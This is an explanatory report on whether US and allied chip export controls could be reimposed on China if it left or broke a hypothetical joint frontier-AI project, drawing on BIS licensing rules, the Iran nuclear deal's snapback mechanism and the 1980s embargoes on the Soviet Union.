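# Could chip export controls on China be reimposed if it left or broke a joint AI project?

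## What would be relaxed, and what would it mean to take it back?

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge companies may send abroad, and to whom. Since 2018 the United States has tightened them to limit China's access to advanced semiconductors, including the AI chips used to train and run AI systems. The joint project considered here is a hypothetical, internationally run programme to develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), with China as a member. China would have little to gain from joining if it could not buy the hardware, so the United States and its allies would probably have to offer relief, meaning that they would relax some controls as a condition of Chinese membership or a reward for it.

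Suppose the other members relax their controls when China joins, and for four years Chinese companies receive chips, chipmaking machines, visiting engineers and training. In the fifth year, Beijing announces that it is leaving, or inspectors find an undeclared data centre. The other members can refuse the next shipment and call their engineers home, but they cannot take back the chips already running in Chinese data centres or the manufacturing knowledge that Chinese engineers have gained. The strength of the threat to reimpose controls therefore depends on how much of the relief the other members could still withhold by then.

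As of December 2026, no joint AI project exists. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI in September, around Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, named Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as its leaders and mentioned a first round of talks and a planned channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the second round. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington kept chip controls out of its proposal for the incident channel. Under current policy, according to The Indian Express,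 vetted Chinese firms may buy Nvidia's older H200 and H20 chips under licence, but not the more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips. Bessent said on 20 November that he expected no change in that policy, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump and Xi are days from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), but on 3 December senators of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips that smugglers had taken to China. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A joint project would require more of both sides than a treaty.

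### Controls and licences

Export controls usually require a licence rather than ban sales outright. The government publishes a list of items, and anyone who wants to send one to certain countries or buyers must first get a licence, which is official permission for the transaction. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both commercial and military uses. BIS also sets the policy for judging applications, which can matter more to an exporter than the list itself. It may presume approval, presume denial, or judge each case on its merits.

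BIS can restrict sales to particular buyers as well as sales of particular items. Its Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that it regards as a risk to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. BIS can also control goods made outside the United States, through its foreign direct product rule. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS extended that rule to any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. For chipmaking machines, Washington also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls closer to its own. Relaxing the controls and reimposing them would both need those governments' cooperation.

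The licence requirement for advanced chips covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight. A Chinese company that has lawfully bought such a chip may therefore need American permission to pass it to another company in China. This gives Washington some legal hold over goods already in China, but BIS has had trouble even inspecting the licensed buyers there, according to the Congressional Research Service.

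To relax the controls, BIS could remove an item from the list, or keep it listed and grant licences for it, as it has done with the H200 since January 2026. Governments can also suspend a measure until a fixed date. China and the United States did this with some of their tariffs and other trade restrictions in October 2025, and have since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the licence requirement is still in force, officials can end the relief by refusing the next application. If they have deleted it, they have to write it again, and companies whose business depends on its absence will object. An agreement could try to settle the matter in advance with a snapback, a procedure for restoring lifted restrictions without a new negotiation, as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did.

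### What there is to relax

Finished AI chips are the simplest item. BIS sets its limits by a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly its processing power per unit of area. Relief could mean higher limits, or licences for chips that exceed the existing ones. It could also extend to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS began controlling sales of this memory to all of China in 2024, and some experts see it as a chokepoint for China's own AI chips, including Huawei's.

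Relaxing controls on chipmaking equipment would be the larger concession, because a machine keeps producing chips for years after it is sold. This equipment includes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and the tools that etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip. American controls on it have been uneven, so relaxing them would expand access that China already partly has. The Congressional Research Service found that Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads the Chinese effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could still buy American equipment.

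Those machines need spare parts, adjustment and software updates, much of which come from the firms that built them. Servicing and parts deserve separate treatment because a government can allow the sale of a machine and later forbid servicing it. A bill in Congress could require non-American companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, to stop both supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*.

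Know-how covers design software, design files, manufacturing recipes and the experience of people who have run a production line. Much of it moves freely. The Congressional Research Service listed training for Chinese staff, open-source technology, and research and development among the channels still open in 2025, and noted that American joint ventures and research centres in China had supported some Chinese advances in chips. A joint project would presumably add to this even if no government relaxed its rules, since scientists who work together learn from one another.

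### Stock and flow

Renewed controls would restrict the flow of new chips, parts, service and updates to China, but would leave in place the stock that suppliers had already delivered. They would weaken that stock only to the extent that it depends on the flow to keep working. China could keep the stock working longer by stockpiling parts, and the controls would no longer affect it once other suppliers could provide compatible parts, service and updates.

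The items differ a good deal in how much they depend on their supplier after delivery. An AI chip needs electricity, cooling and software, but it will run without further help from its maker until it fails or becomes obsolete. A lithography machine depends more on its supplier. Know-how, once learned, is almost entirely the recipient's to keep, though it becomes dated as the industry moves on.

Relief in the form of rented computing would be much easier to withdraw than relief in the form of delivered chips, because the foreign operator can end a rental by closing an account. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China will have computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2026 and will add about 1.3 million more in 2027. A perfect embargo from 1 January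 2027 would stop whatever part of the 1.3 million comes from abroad. Most of the 1.7 million would keep working, but Chinese companies would lose the computing they rent from data centres in other countries, which is about 23% of their AI computing. If that share holds for the year-end total, they rent the equivalent of about 400,000 chips. Before BIS moved to restrict remote access in November 2026, the same estimate had it supplying about half of the growth in 2027. These are one think tank's numbers, reported second-hand, but the difference between rented and delivered computing matters more here than the exact values.

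The boundary also moves when buyers see a cutoff coming. BIS takes time to prepare a rule and sometimes issues general licences that let sales continue for a while after the rule takes effect. The Congressional Research Service warns that Chinese firms can use such intervals to stockpile. It adds that antitrust terms China imposed on Nvidia in 2020 oblige the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. The law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that even the November rule let qualifying cargoes already aboard a carrier complete their journey by 21 December and gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences.

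About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited by The Indian Express. By BIS's measure of processing performance, an H200 counts about the same as an H100, so this shipment is about a third as large as China's entire estimated stock. With a few days' notice of a rupture, chips waiting there might be moved to the mainland in time to count as stock rather than flow.

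### Three senses of "reversible"

People who say that export controls can be reimposed may mean any of three things. The narrowest is that the restriction is legally back in force, which can happen quickly. In 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, and it withdrew the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Officials imposed and lifted that rule within one season, but they were using it as leverage in a trade dispute. Reimposing controls that companies have gone years without would be harder.

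Commercial reversal means that the trade stops, and trade does not always follow the law. Washington permits sales of the H200, yet Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping Hopper-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of them under licence in the quarter to 25 October. Chinese regulators, who want less dependence on American technology, had also withheld approval for large-scale imports. Exporting Blackwell chips to China is illegal, but The Indian Express describes research that found numerical traces in published Chinese AI models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell hardware. That evidence is indirect. Jensen Huang gave more direct evidence of smuggling when he acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over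 Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026).

An older case is better documented. In 2015, BIS restricted sales to China's National University of Defense Technology by adding it to the Entity List. Cadence Design Systems, an American software company, kept selling the university chip-design tools until 2021. In July 2025, Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million in penalties.

The most demanding sense is reversal of capability, in which China loses the advantage that relief gave it. What counts as losing it depends on the baseline. China might fall back to the level it had reached before it joined, which would require its chips to wear out or its factories to stall. It might fall back to the level it would have reached without relief, which nobody can observe. Or it might keep everything and still lose ground because the other members keep improving while it cannot. This relative decline is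 the most plausible version, but also the slowest, so it would do little to protect the other members if they fear something China could do in the next twelve months with the chips it already has.

Domestic substitution, the replacement of imported chips, tools, parts or services with Chinese ones, works against any such decline. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own range of chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), though he was defending his government's policy at the time. Huawei has announced that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, but this is a company's promise and doesn't show how many it can make. Earlier sales provide more solid evidence. The Congressional Research Service judges that American licensing before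 2018 helped China develop some competitive capabilities by letting firms sell it a wide range of semiconductor products and services. Later controls limited what China could add but did not undo what it had already learned.

Success in one sense is therefore little evidence of success in the others. The precedents of Iran, the Soviet Union and China after 1989, and the legal and technical tools available now, need to be tested against each sense.

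### Leaving and cheating

The controls would return if China defected, which means either withdrawing from the joint project or seriously violating its terms while remaining a member. Withdrawal is easier to recognise, because Beijing would announce it, the date would be known, and nobody would need to prove anything. But the agreement might well permit withdrawal, as treaties often do, and China could then argue that it had broken no promise and deserved no penalty. Diplomats would also normally want a notice period, which would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips.

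Someone has to decide whether a violation has occurred. Sometimes the facts are plain, as they would be if China barred inspectors from a site or openly trained a rival system that the agreement forbids. Governments can then start deciding at once whether to end the relief, but that decision is political. They can disagree about whether the breach is serious enough, and those whose companies sell most to China have a reason to think it is not.

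A concealed violation is worse for the other members because the relief continues while they are unaware of the cheating. China might run an undeclared data centre or divert the project's chips to a military laboratory. If China imports 500,000 chips a year under the relief and the violation stays hidden for two years, it will have added a million chips to its stock before anyone proposes reimposing controls. Discovery also takes time, because suspicion is followed by an accusation and then by a dispute over evidence that intelligence agencies may not want to show.

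The smuggling affair gives some idea of how long it can take to prove smuggling, even when the seller is looking for it. Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The chips typically went to data centres inside finished computers, which often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. The Associated Press reported that, as of 3 December, Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China, and the Justice Department was still investigating. Proof of smuggling would not establish whether the Chinese state had ordered it, tolerated it or failed to notice it, and only some of those would count as defection by China.

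## How did snapback work in the Iran nuclear deal?

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set the penalty for a violation in advance. Any one participating government could declare a violation, and the voting rules prevented countries friendly to Iran from blocking the penalty.

On 14 July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran promised to limit its enrichment of uranium, a process that yields reactor fuel at low levels and bomb material at high ones, and the other parties promised relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The UN sanctions would end only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, confirmed that Iran had taken a list of agreed steps. The UN's *Security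 Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reports that the American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the Council that Iran would give up 98% of its enriched uranium and two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching.

### Turning the veto around

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. If the Council had simply lifted its sanctions in 2015, bringing them back would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. The deal avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would bring them back.

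Under paragraphs 11 and 12, a participating government starts the process by notifying the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance of commitments". It does not need a finding by the IAEA or a court. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to continue the relief. If no member has submitted such a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so, which prevents members from stalling the process by not submitting one.

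If the Council adopts the draft, the sanctions stay off. Otherwise, the terms of six resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010 return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day and "apply in the same manner as they applied before".

If Britain makes the complaint and the other fourteen Security Council members want the relief to continue, Britain can veto the draft resolution to continue it, and the sanctions return. Russia and China, which both voted for this arrangement in 2015, can't use their own vetoes to prevent this, because they want the draft to pass. Mohammadhossein Sedehi, a doctoral student in international law at Oxford, calls this a "reverse veto" in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, which also sets out the legal dispute that followed.

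The 30 days also gave the parties a deadline for bargaining. Under paragraph 13, if the complaining government told the Council within that period that the issue was resolved, the sanctions relief continued unchanged.

The mechanism also had an expiry date. Paragraph 8 set the whole resolution to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption day. After that, the old sanctions could no longer return by this route. Paragraph 9 cancelled the expiry if snapback had already taken effect. The procedure took 30 days, so a government that wanted to use it had to notify the Council by about mid-September 2025.

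### Contracts, and Iran's answer

Companies were unlikely to sign long contracts with Iran if a single government could make those contracts illegal within a month. Paragraph 14 of Resolution 2231 offers some protection, since the returning sanctions "do not apply with retroactive effect to contracts signed" before the date of return. But the contract and its execution must be consistent with the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 "and the previous resolutions", which contain the sanctions. On a plain reading, then, a company could not use an old contract to keep delivering goods that the restored sanctions forbid. It could be sure only that nobody would punish it for business that had been lawful at the time, an assurance it has under paragraph 15 as well.

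Paragraph 29 also protects suppliers by calling on governments to ensure that Iran and Iranian companies cannot bring claims over contracts that the sanctions prevented a supplier from performing. Paragraph 24 keeps sanctions exemptions in effect after snapback for a few projects that made Iran's programme less dangerous, such as rebuilding the Arak reactor to an agreed design and exporting surplus enriched uranium.

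In paragraph 13, the Council "notes Iran's statement" that it would treat a return of the sanctions, "in whole or in part", as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. The Council recorded this warning but did not grant Iran a right to stop. In the Council, a government that wanted to punish a small breach therefore had to choose between bringing back all six resolutions, which would probably end the deal, and doing nothing.

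### Three attempts at reversal

The United States was the first to reverse its sanctions relief, and it did so without using the UN procedure. It left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions under its own law, although the IAEA had not found Iran in breach. It had kept its sanctions over terrorism and human rights throughout, and it needed no other government's consent to restore the rest. The UN relief stayed legally in force, but the American measures also threatened foreign companies that dealt with Iran. In a joint letter that Sedehi quotes, Iran, Russia and China later complained that the European parties had gone along with the American measures. This was close to a purely commercial reversal, in which trade stopped while international law still allowed it. Iran began to reduce its own commitments almost a year after the US withdrawal.

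In August 2020 the United States also tried to use snapback. It argued that it still could after leaving the deal, because paragraph 10 of the resolution still listed it by name among the "JCPOA participants". Most of the Council, including Britain and France, replied that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's president declined to act on the notification, so no vote took place. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but other governments did not treat them as restored, and the next American administration withdrew the claim in 2021. The reverse veto could override any objection to the penalty, but not the other members' refusal to recognise a government's right to use it.

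Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim to that right because they had never left the deal. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the mechanism was due to expire. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June. The Europeans had offered to postpone snapback if Iran accounted for its highly enriched uranium, met its obligations to the IAEA and resumed direct talks with Washington. The American delegate told the Council in March 2026 that Iran had rejected all of this, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), a machine-made transcript of that meeting. Iran's foreign minister, by contrast, pointed to an agreement on inspections that he had signed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, and said he had also reached an understanding with his French counterpart that American pressure had undone.

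South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, put forward the draft that paragraph 11 required. The Council rejected it on 19 September, with more members against than in favor, so Britain and France did not need their vetoes. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 to allow more time for talks, but the extension was an ordinary resolution and did not get enough votes. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, which was 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, so officials cite both dates.

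### Did the sanctions come back?

On paper, snapback restored the six resolutions. They ban the supply of nuclear technology and materials to Iran, impose an arms embargo, forbid trade in missile technology and freeze the assets of people and companies linked to the programme. They also require Iran to suspend enrichment. Snapback also restored on paper the 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, in which all fifteen Council members oversee the sanctions, and a panel of independent experts to investigate violations.

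Russia and China deny that snapback happened. Their main legal objection is that the Europeans skipped the JCPOA's own dispute procedure. Under that procedure, a complaint goes to a joint commission of the parties for 15 days, to their foreign ministers for another 15 and to an advisory board for 15 more, and the commission then considers the board's opinion for five days. Russia and China argue that a government may go to the Security Council only after those 50 days. The Europeans say that they opened the procedure in 2020. Russia answers that it never properly started, and Sedehi notes that the joint commission did not convene and that the later stages never took place.

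The three governments also argue that a party that breaks an agreement cannot use the agreement's penalties, a principle lawyers call the "clean hands" doctrine. They accuse the Europeans of failing to deliver the economic benefits they had promised Iran, and of keeping some of their own sanctions after October 2023, when the deal required those sanctions to end. The International Court of Justice has treated the doctrine with caution, and Sedehi thinks the argument would be stronger if it rested on reciprocity and good faith.

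The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans. Under paragraph 11, a government only has to give notification of what it believes is significant non-performance, with no required earlier step. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's own procedures. But the JCPOA is an annex to the resolution, so the two should arguably be read together. The Europeans had also weakened their position by telling Iran, when it cut back its commitments in response to the American exit, that it had not exhausted the dispute procedure.

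UN staff and the IAEA have acted as though the sanctions returned, and so have some other governments. In March 2026, France told the Council that states from several regions had asked the committee for exemptions, and the United States said the committee had approved the requests it received. A government that thought the sanctions had expired would have no reason to ask for an exemption.

### A committee without a chair

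Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions, but they have kept the Council from supervising them. The 1737 Committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision by objecting within ten days of the chair proposing it. In the first year, the two countries blocked the committee's quarterly reports and updates to the list of sanctioned companies and people. They also rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee has had no chair in 2026.

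The dispute has also held up Council business unrelated to Iran. European members insisted that any deal on chairs for the Council's committees in 2026 include the 1737 Committee, which Russia called blackmail. By August the Council still had not agreed on a chair for any committee, a deadlock that Massoud (2026) described as a record in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

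On 17 September 2026, the United States proposed renewing the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The drafters of 2015 had reversed the veto for the return of the sanctions, but not for later decisions such as renewing the panel. As before the deal, renewal required regular positive votes, which any permanent member could veto. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, points out that the Council had never managed to appoint a panel, so the veto made little practical difference at the time.

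Britain's ambassador said after the veto that the sanctions "remain fully in force", and legally she is probably right. But with nobody to report violations, governments run less risk in ignoring the sanctions. Washington accuses Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and, in January 2026, supplying it with attack helicopters. An expert panel would normally investigate such claims, so a country facing them would have a motive to block the panel. France has said it will look at other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team of like-minded governments, similar to the one set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

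Neither side has changed its position since. The Council can still meet on the subject, because adopting an agenda is a procedural matter and can't be vetoed. On 27 October it voted to do so by the same margin of eleven to two. On 2 December Iran wrote to the UN Secretary-General to reject his latest report on Resolution 2231, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). Iran holds that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, and that every mandate and reporting duty under it ended then too.

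### What the sanctions left in place

When the deal was new, Power told the Council that it would cut Iran's enriched uranium from enough for ten nuclear weapons to a fraction of the amount needed for one. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%. France's delegate told the Council in June 2026 that the stockpile was potentially enough for about ten explosive devices (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026).

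Iran had given up nearly all its enriched uranium and most of its centrifuges. Within about six years of starting to cut back its commitments, it again had enough uranium for roughly ten bombs, by these officials' estimates. It could rebuild its stockpile because the deal had removed equipment and uranium but not the knowledge of how to build and run centrifuges. American sanctions were back in force throughout that period, and they may have slowed the work but did not prevent it.

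The effect of the restored UN sanctions is hard to isolate. They took effect three months after a bombing campaign. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, except one at Isfahan that Iran had declared to the IAEA but never let it inspect. A second war began in February 2026. Anything Iran has failed to rebuild since then might be due to the sanctions, the bombing or a decision by its leaders.

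After the bombing, it was still unclear what had happened to Iran's uranium. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 the Bushehr power station was the only site still open to them. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Snapback did not cause the loss of access, since the inspectors had left in June 2025 for their own safety, but it has not restored access either. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years, but the Council's members disagreed about whether its sanctions on Iran were in force.

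### From centrifuges to chips

The American exit of 2018 is a closer legal parallel for chip controls than the European snapback of 2025, because the United States sets export controls under its own law. If China defected from a joint project, BIS could restore a licence requirement without asking the Security Council, where China would veto it, and American officials would enforce it without a UN committee. The allies that make chipmaking equipment would have to act under their own laws, but they would not need a UN vote either. The drawback is that a country with this freedom can also reimpose controls when the other side has not cheated, as China saw the United States do to Iran in 2018.

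The reverse vote could still be useful among the suppliers. If relief ended unless every supplier voted to continue it, neither Japan nor the Netherlands could keep the trade open by hesitating to act. But any such rule has to cover enforcement as well as the decision to reimpose controls. Iran had no seat on the Security Council and depended on Russia and China to obstruct the committee for it, whereas China would be a member of the joint project. If the project's inspectors or compliance board needed China's agreement to publish a report, appoint staff or renew a mandate, China could block their work directly.

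The contract clause would matter more for chips than it did for Iran, because chip orders are large and buyers place them long in advance. If the clause protected every contract signed before reimposition, Chinese companies could order several years' worth of chips as soon as relations worsened and receive them after the controls returned. Paragraph 14 is narrower because it does not protect deliveries that the restored rules forbid. A version for chips would need the same limit, and probably also something like paragraph 29, so that Chinese buyers could not sue Nvidia or ASML for failing to deliver products the sellers were no longer allowed to ship.

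A joint AI project would differ from the Iran deal in the kind of relief it offered. Iran gave up uranium and centrifuges in exchange for trade, money and access to its assets. While both sides kept to the deal, Iran's nuclear programme was smaller than before, so when the deal failed the other parties were in a better position than if Iran had gone on enriching throughout. In a joint AI project, the relief would itself be the sensitive technology. Each year of Chinese compliance would add chips and machines to China's stock, so the other members would face a stronger China if it later left or broke the agreement than when it joined. Negotiators could try to offset this by asking China to give something up at the start, as Iran did before its relief began. But Resolution 2231 did not oblige Iran to return what it had bought during the years of relief, and a similar clause for chips would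 leave those already delivered in China.

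## What happened when the US cut technology trade with the Soviet Union in 1980?

Around 1970 the United States began to dismantle the near-total embargo it had kept on the Soviet bloc for almost twenty years. For the next decade American companies sold the Soviet Union grain, computers and factory machinery. In January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter cut off much of this trade. The Soviet Union had gained much of its benefit from the technology itself, as China would in a joint AI project. But no agreement specified when the controls would return, so the United States had to win its allies' support after the invasion.

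### Ball bearings and trucks

In August 1972, the Commerce Department approved the sale to the Soviet Union of 168 precision grinding machines from the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont. The machines finish miniature ball bearings, which are used in civilian aircraft and in the gyroscopes that guide long-range missiles. Less than a year later, the Soviet Union began flight tests of missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and critics said the American machines had made these missiles possible. US intelligence agencies came to doubt this, according to *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981), a study for the RAND Corporation. The grinders had arrived too late to be crucial to that generation of missiles, and the Soviet Union already owned similar machines from other countries.

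Soviet engineers then learned to build such precise machines themselves, which matters more to whether controls can be reimposed. The Il'ich factory in Leningrad had tried in the late 1950s and failed. Bryant's president toured it around the end of the 1960s and told his hosts that they would gain nothing even if he gave them all his drawings. In 1971 Soviet planners decided to try again. By about 1974 the factory had shown a commission from Moscow two Bryant machines, two exact copies and two machines of its own design, and all six passed the test. It had built 53 of the new machines by 1977. With a second factory helping, output reached 209 in 1978 and 234 in 1979, so one year's production exceeded the entire Bryant order.

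These figures come from the Soviet press, and Gustafson treats them with some caution. If they are roughly right, the Soviet Union no longer needed to import grinders by the time Carter acted, so a ban would not have deprived it of anything it needed. Soviet planners made their first decision to replace imports in 1971, when relations with Washington were good and trade was about to grow. Demand for bearings was rising, imports cost scarce foreign currency, and a Leningrad newspaper later reported that there had been worry that Bryant might refuse to sell for political reasons.

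The Kama River plant, the largest truck factory in the world, ran on an IBM computer and other American equipment that the Nixon and Ford administrations had licensed. By 1977, the US government knew that some of the plant's trucks were going to the Soviet military. In late 1979, a Commerce Department official, Lawrence Brady, told Congress that this military use violated American export controls. The Secretary of Commerce disagreed, because the licences had not said how the Soviet Union could use the plant's products. The computer's licence restricted only the computer's technical capability. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says that Kama trucks later turned up in Afghanistan. If the members of a joint AI project licensed chips to China on similarly loose terms, China could use them for military purposes without committing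 a violation that would trigger a snapback.

### What Carter stopped, and how fast

On 4 January 1980, within two weeks of the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter suspended licensing for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union. The order covered existing licences as well as new applications, and exporters returned more than 1,000 licences to the Commerce Department. In April officials began to review them under stricter rules. They cancelled over 500 without a review because the licences had expired or the goods had already shipped. Of the 476 they reviewed, they reinstated 281, revoked 120, and cancelled or dropped the rest.

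The legal reversal was therefore almost immediate, but the Soviet Union already had much of what the licences covered. The change was more thorough for new sales. According to OTA, the US government denied every application to sell high technology to the Soviet Union in the 18 months to the end of September 1981.

The United States and fourteen allies coordinated their export controls on communist countries mainly through COCOM, an informal committee made up of Japan and all of NATO except Iceland and Spain. Members kept a common list of restricted goods, but a government could ask the others to allow a particular sale as an exception. After the invasion, the United States stopped requesting exceptions for the Soviet Union, apart from a few for purposes such as public health, and persuaded the other members to adopt the same "no exceptions" policy.

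This was the most useful thing the allies did, and they could do it quickly because the list already existed. Adding to the list took much longer. COCOM held its first high-level meeting on broadly overhauling the system in January 1982, two years after the invasion. Oil and gas equipment was still not on the list at the end of that year, so European companies could keep selling it without asking for an exception. American officials had more success with single items, when they could document that the Soviet military had used a specific Western technology to make or deploy weapons. Members of a joint project might likewise persuade one another more easily with an inspector's evidence of a specific diversion than with a general complaint about Chinese conduct.

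Carter also restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, which needed grain to feed its livestock. The United States had agreed to sell it up to 25 million tonnes of wheat and corn between October 1979 and September 1980. Carter cut this to 8 million, the amount an earlier agreement protected from export controls. In the same month his officials asked the other large exporters not to replace the missing grain. Canada, Australia and the European Economic Community promised not to, but they took this to mean they could keep selling their normal amounts. Argentina refused to take part in sanctions, and its new crop would be ready to ship in May.

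In February Carter added phosphates, which go into fertiliser. He also barred parts for the engine assembly lines at Kama River, which stopped the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand from delivering an $8 million line.

### Who took over the trade

The Soviet Union replaced about half of the embargoed grain in the first half of 1980 and nearly all of it in the second half. The US Department of Agriculture had expected Soviet imports to fall 9 million tonnes short in the marketing year that ended in June, but the shortfall was probably between 3 and 6 million. Soviet meat production fell by 2.6% in 1980, but record meat imports kept consumption per person steady. Some analysts blame the embargo for the drop in production, and others blame a decline that had already begun.

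Domestic pressure to end the grain embargo grew as its effect on the Soviet Union faded. The embargo became an issue in the 1980 presidential campaign, and Ronald Reagan lifted it on 24 April 1981, less than sixteen months after it began, while Soviet forces were still in Afghanistan. The US government had spent slightly more than $2 billion supporting grain prices to protect farmers. American suppliers had provided 74% of Soviet imports of wheat and coarse grains in 1978–79, but only 24% in 1980–81. Their share recovered only to 34% the next year, after the embargo had ended.

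Congress then made another grain embargo harder to impose. A 1981 law required the government to compensate farmers if a president singled out their exports, and a 1982 law protected existing contracts for delivery within 270 days of an embargo. Machinery makers lacked the votes that won farmers this protection. Unlike the contract clause in the Iran deal, the 1982 law let deliveries continue after an embargo began.

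The Soviet Union also found another supplier for machinery, ordering a replacement for the Ingersoll-Rand engine line from Comau, a division of the Italian carmaker Fiat. The Reagan administration told Congress that the ban had "greatly delayed" the expansion of engine production at Kama River and probably prevented the Soviet Union from building a substantial number of trucks. The administration was defending its own policy. Its claim about expansion does not suggest that the ban on parts had stopped the lines already running.

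Besides losing the order, Ingersoll-Rand gave up $60 million in proposed sales of automotive equipment to the Soviet Union and East Germany after insurers would no longer cover them against political risk. American exports to the Soviet Union fell from $3.6 billion in 1979 to $1.5 billion in 1980. Many American companies stopped selling there, but Soviet buyers often found other suppliers. Although the allies had promised not to exploit the American restrictions on grain and high technology, OTA found that European companies had won several major contracts that American companies could not fulfil.

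### The pipeline dispute

On 29 December 1981, after the Polish government had declared martial law, Reagan imposed an embargo of his own, halting American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The main project involved was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks were lending much of the money and European companies were supplying most of the equipment, but some of their turbines used General Electric rotors and blades. The order therefore affected contracts in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany.

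In June 1982 Reagan went further and barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies that made products under American licences, from supplying the pipeline, even when the goods contained no American parts. The ban also covered contracts that companies had already signed and exports that the US government had already licensed.

The allied governments had not agreed to this. France and Britain ordered the companies concerned to honour their contracts. On 26 August a French subsidiary of the American company Dresser Industries shipped three compressors to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department immediately barred the subsidiary from buying American goods and technology, and later punished firms in Britain, Italy and West Germany as well. On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions. In return the allies had agreed to joint studies on trade with the Soviet Union, although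 the French government denied being party to any bargain.

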